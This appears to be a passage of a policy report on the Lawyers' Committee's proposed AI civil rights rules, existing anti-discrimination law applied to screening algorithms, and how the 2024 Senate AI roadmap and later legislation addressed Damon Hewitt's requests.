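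Under the proposed rules, a woman who applies for a flat would get a notice of no more than 500 words. If the landlord rejected her, she could ask for a free explanation that names at least the three most important factors. She might learn that the model counted an old credit card debt against her and did not factor in her housing voucher, a government subsidy that pays much of her rent. The FTC would have two years to write rules that determine whether she could appeal to a human.

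After a year, the landlord's auditor finds that the tool accepted 350 of 500 white applicants and 250 of 500 Black applicants. This gap alone does not break the law. The landlord can defend the tool by showing that it is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as making sure tenants pay. Rejected applicants can still win by showing that another method would serve that purpose with a smaller gap. For example, they could show that a version that counts vouchers and ignores old card debts predicts payment just as well and would have accepted 320 of the Black applicants.

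The 70 additional people could each claim the greater of $15,000 or three times their losses. At $15,000 each, their claims would total $1.05 million, and a court could add punitive damages and legal fees. A state attorney general could seek the greater of $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the landlord's average annual revenue. If the flats bring in $40 million a year, 4 percent is $1.6 million. The software company could face claims too.

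To count a tool as safe under the bill's duty of care, a company must reasonably conclude, among other things, that people "can reasonably avoid being affected" by it. Yet Hewitt told the subcommittee that people looking for housing or work often have no choice but to submit to such tools. Read literally, the bill would make a compulsory screening tool unlawful even if its results were fair. A landlord could probably solve this by letting applicants choose a human reviewer, but the drafters left the FTC to decide when companies must offer one.

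### Is existing law enough?

Huddleston's argument that old laws still apply when someone uses AI in elections also applies to housing and jobs. The government's case against Facebook relied on the Fair Housing Act of 1968. In January 2023, in a lawsuit against the screening company SafeRent, the Justice Department told a federal court that the Act also covers tenant-screening algorithms. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024.

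Courts have also applied employment law to the makers of hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over from across the country to join a claim that the tools had screened them out because of their age. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

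Hewitt replied that if existing laws and agency resources were sufficient, "the problem would not be pervasive in the first place". That does not follow, since people break good laws too. His better argument, in the same testimony, was that people rarely know an algorithm was used to assess them and so have no reason to sue. Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. Someone turned down for one flat would have much less reason to suspect an algorithm. The bill's notices and explanations address that problem directly. Unlike the Fair Housing Act, the bill also protects people from discrimination over their source of income, such as a voucher.

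However, the bill offers less protection against age discrimination than existing law. Its list of protected characteristics includes race, sex, disability and income level but not age, so it would not help the older applicants in the Workday case. This looks like an oversight, because Hewitt had complained to the subcommittee about age discrimination in Facebook's advertisements.

### What would it cost, and who would sue?

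When Tillis asked about the unintended consequences of regulation, Hewitt replied that compliance burdens are "sound investments in a freer, fairer, and more innovative future marketplace". That may be true for a landlord with 2,000 flats, but the audit rules don't exempt small businesses, so a landlord with four flats who uses the same scores would also have to pay an independent auditor every year. Many would go back to judging applicants themselves, which has its own history of discrimination. An audit that small landlords could share through the developer would cost less, but the bill requires each deployer to commission its own.

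Under the consent rule, a developer would need each past tenant's permission to train on that person's data. Tenants who fell behind on rent have good reason to refuse, which would leave the developer with an unrepresentative sample. Hewitt pointed out a related problem with testing for bias, which requires sensitive data, including people's race and sex. He argued that people will share this data only if they trust companies not to misuse it. The bill therefore lets companies use personal data for audits without separate consent.

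Businesses would probably object most to the lawsuits. People could sue as a group, and companies could no longer use contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. The required audits would also give claimants' lawyers evidence, since a company would have to publish a summary of any harm its auditor found. Hewitt defended the right to sue on historical grounds. He told the subcommittee that Black people "could not rely on government agencies to defend their rights", so they need to be able to go to court themselves.

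The Wohl robocall case supports him, because the voters and the civic group that sued won a court order before the 2020 election. Yet his organisation's bill could make such a case harder to bring in time. Under the bill, a person who wants to sue must first notify the FTC and the state attorney general, who have up to 60 days to say whether they will join. It is unclear whether the person must wait for an answer. In 2020, a 60-day wait would have taken up nearly all of the nine weeks between the robocalls and the court order.

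## How much of this reached the 2024 Senate roadmap, and what has happened since?

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024, six months after Hewitt's forum. The group's four members touched on all his main subjects but endorsed only one of his principles outright, data protection. On most of the others, they asked Senate committees to consider whether to act. Congress has since enacted none of the civil rights rules he asked for, and since 2025 the federal government has retreated from some of the existing law that the roadmap relied on.

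### Hewitt's requests and the senators' wording

The roadmap was nonbinding advice to the committees that draft bills. The hosts sometimes said they supported a law, but more often they only encouraged committees to "consider" or "explore" whether one was needed. The table compares their wording with Hewitt's five principles from November 2023, the enforcement principle he added in December, and his two main requests about elections.

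| Hewitt's request | What the hosts wrote | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ban algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact | Existing civil rights law must "consistently and effectively apply" to AI, and committees should look for gaps | Firm on existing law, "consider" on new law |
| Test systems before and after release | Committees should work out when the law ought to require evaluation before release | "Develop" a framework, not a requirement |
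| Duty of care, with liability | Committees should ask whether developers and deployers need new or clearer standards | "Consider whether" |
| Transparency and explanation | Committees should consider disclosure rules and look at "if and when" to require explanations | "Consider" and "explore" |
| Data protection | Congress should pass a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" | "Supports" |
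| Enforcement by agencies, states and individuals | Committees should consider how to enforce any liability standards (no mention of private lawsuits) | "Consider" |
| Company safeguards against election falsehoods | Companies should adopt "robust protections" before the 2024 election | "Encourages", so voluntary |
| Deterring people who deceive voters | Committees should look for ways to deter AI fraud, particularly against the elderly and veterans (no mention of voters) | "Explore" |

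The hosts relied mainly on existing law to address discrimination. They wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. A lender, for instance, must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, which is hard if nobody can tell which factors led to the rejection. The hosts also wanted any new legislation to give regulators the information they need for enforcement. That would partly address Hewitt's complaint that people rarely know an algorithm has assessed them, although the information would go to regulators rather than applicants.

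The hosts were much vaguer about disparate impact. They acknowledged that "some have concerns" about it, and asked committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". American courts had applied the doctrine to employers since 1971, so "some have concerns" was an odd way to describe it. Elsewhere they wrote that AI should not "directly or inadvertently" violate antidiscrimination law, which suggests they accepted that a company can break the law without meaning to.

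The hosts' approach to testing differed from Hewitt's. Forum participants had proposed several ways to decide which systems need the strictest rules, including by what people use them for, as the Online Civil Rights Act does, and by technical measures such as the amount of computation. The hosts favoured rules focused on a system's capabilities. Such rules make sense for a model that might help someone design a weapon, but a program that scores tenants may be capable of very little and still do harm because landlords rely on it. The hosts also allowed for "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses" if committees found them necessary.

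The roadmap made one recommendation on each subject of Hewitt's December testimony, housing and lending. The hosts asked committees to investigate "the opportunities and risks" of AI in housing, while recognising that existing laws are useful. On finance they went further and encouraged legislation to make sure firms use "accurate and representative data". That would help where the training data includes too few Black borrowers for a model to assess them well, but not with the problem Hewitt stressed most, which is that even accurate financial data reflects past exclusion.

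Data protection was the closest match. The hosts wanted a privacy law to limit how much data companies collect, require consent and deal with data brokers, which Hewitt had warned could sell lists of Black voters. But their list of what the law should cover left out discriminatory uses of data. That omission soon mattered in the House of Representatives, where drafters removed the civil rights section from the American Privacy Rights Act, the main privacy bill of the time, in June 2024. Civil rights groups objected. A week after the removal, the committee cancelled its vote on the bill, though probably more because Republican leaders opposed it than because of those objections.

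On elections, the hosts favoured watermarking and grants to help local election offices prepare for AI. A watermark is a signal that an AI tool hides in the pictures or sound it produces, so that software can later recognise them as artificial. Watermarking would not have helped against the Wohl robocall, which an actress recorded, and would do little for a voter who hears a cloned voice on the phone and cannot check it. The grants fit Hewitt's concerns better, because an office with more staff and better security could respond faster to a false report that a polling place had closed.

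### The $32 billion target

The hosts were far more specific about money. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, and suggested emergency funding to get there. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. This too was only a recommendation, but it included a long list of programmes. No agency on the list has enforcing fair housing or employment law as its main job.

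The hosts also cited six bills by number in the roadmap. One would have regulators look for gaps in the rules on AI in finance, but none would ban algorithmic discrimination. The hosts did not mention the Algorithmic Accountability Act, one of several proposals that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had drawn on for its model bill.

One explanation is that the hosts set out to identify "areas of consensus". According to their summary of the second forum, everyone there agreed that the government should invest at least as much as the commission had recommended. Derrick Johnson, the president of the NAACP, attended. Nobody had to give anything up to agree to that, but a duty of care or a right to sue would impose costs on companies, and participants such as Huddleston saw no need for new rules. Two of the four hosts were Republicans, so a report based on consensus was likely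 to be stronger on spending than on liability. But the hosts chose to focus on consensus, and they could have set out the proposals on which people disagreed.

### What the hosts took from the forums

The roadmap's appendix has a paragraph on each forum, and these summaries are the best public evidence of what the hosts remembered. Their summary of the fourth forum, on high-impact AI, reflects the civil rights arguments fairly well. They wrote that some participants had warned that biased data could lead to "harmful biased outputs", and that some wanted developers to test systems for effects on civil rights and public safety before deployment.

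Their summary of the fifth forum, which Hewitt attended, mentions neither race nor voter suppression. It covers deepfakes, chatbots, disinformation and the loss of trust, and suggests that state and local elections may be the biggest targets because they get less media attention. Hewitt had described a campaign aimed at Black voters, but the summary describes a threat to "the electorate". Schumer's closing remarks were similarly general, at least in his first conclusion. He said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) that AI "poses serious risks to the health of our democracy".

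The roadmap does not show whether the senators listened to Hewitt or ignored him. Each summary compresses hours of talk into one paragraph, and the hosts attributed points to "some participants" without naming them and published no transcript. Many others had asked for the same things. Rice called for bias checks a week before Hewitt did, and more than 85 groups had set out shared demands in October. Melanie Campbell, whose organisation brought the Wohl case, also gave the fifth forum a statement (Campbell, *Statement of Melanie L. Campbell*).

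The roadmap's privacy passage resembles the data rules in the Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act, but this is weak evidence that the roadmap drew on that bill. The Lawyers' Committee had adapted parts of it from an earlier House privacy bill, which the senators' staff could read for themselves.

### "More like a treadmill"

Hewitt said he was "deeply disappointed". In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's press release, *Legislation Needed Now to Prevent Discrimination and Other Harms*, he said that what the senators called a roadmap "seems more like a treadmill", with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement". He also called it "completely devoid of substantive recommendations or legislative steps" on the issues that civil rights groups had raised. That was an exaggeration, because the Lawyers' Committee acknowledged in the same release that the senators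 had urged Congress to pass a privacy law and increase funding for election administration. His criticism was fairer on discrimination, where the senators had not endorsed any new rule.

His organisation also complained that the senators had said nothing about AI in policing, criminal justice and immigration enforcement. The hosts' summary lists criminal justice and immigration among the subjects of the fourth forum, but they made no civil rights recommendation on either. The roadmap's one proposal on immigration would bring in more skilled workers. On law enforcement, the hosts wanted agencies to use data analytics more against drug trafficking. They did suggest that committees review whether some uses of AI "should be either extremely limited or banned", and a committee could have considered facial recognition in such a review.

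Maya Wiley was more positive. In *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship*, published by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, she called the roadmap "a first small step" and welcomed its support for data protection and for consulting workers. But she thought that its focus on innovation and industry "overshadows the real-world harms", and that it did not go far enough on election disinformation. She and Hewitt disagreed more about how much credit the roadmap deserved for being bipartisan than about what it lacked.

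The hosts had answered this kind of criticism in the roadmap itself. They called it a complement to the work of committees and "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals", and hoped it would build momentum for legislation. That is a reasonable defence of a first report, and committees did have the power to go further, but they had less than eight months before that Congress ended. Miller (2024) recalled in *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act* that Schumer had told reporters the previous November that AI legislation was "months, not days, not years" away, yet six months later his working group was still asking committees whether legislation was needed.

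### The AI Civil Rights Act

The model bill had a clearer effect outside the roadmap. On 24 September 2024 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*. Its sections on discrimination and auditing follow the model closely, sometimes in nearly the same words. It also keeps the private right of action and applies to policing, bail and immigration enforcement. Markey's bill adds age, the model's most obvious omission, to the protected characteristics. However, it has no separate part on data protection, and it calls for a study of explanations, whereas the model would give people a right to ask for an explanation.

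The 2024 bill never got out of committee. Markey and several House Democrats reintroduced it on 2 December 2025 "in partnership with" Hewitt's organisation, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025). At the launch, Hewitt said that inadequate testing reduces people's lives "to laboratory conditions", according to TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025). Markey cited the disputed figure that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black mortgage applicants. The Senate bill has five sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US SB3308* (2025). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

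Bills on election deepfakes had support from both parties but also stalled. The Senate Rules Committee approved three of them on the day the roadmap came out, but none became law in that Congress. The best known, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban deceptive AI imitations of federal candidates. It could have covered the fake Biden call, but not a cloned election official or the invented "Tamika Taylor". Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the new version in June 2026.

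### The retreat since 2025

The roadmap assumed that federal agencies would enforce existing laws. Six weeks before it appeared, several agencies had promised to do so in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). They wrote that their powers apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

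An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal housing and employment law. This strengthens Hewitt's historical argument for a private right of action.

The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's law by name and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that civil rights advocates were still warning in August 2026 that federal policy could stop states from regulating discriminatory AI.

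A month later nine organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS, objected to part of a digital assets bill. Common Cause and others (2026) told Senate leaders that this part would let financial firms obtain "sweeping exemptions" from existing law for AI test projects. The Lawyers' Committee was not among the nine.

Hewitt still leads the Lawyers' Committee. In September 2026 he contributed an essay to *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues (2026), on why state law is critical for civil rights. Colorado shows how hard it can be to protect civil rights through state law. Two days after the roadmap came out, the state's governor signed a law requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-impact decisions. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May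 before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, keeps notices, explanations and human review, but drops the duty of care and the impact assessments.
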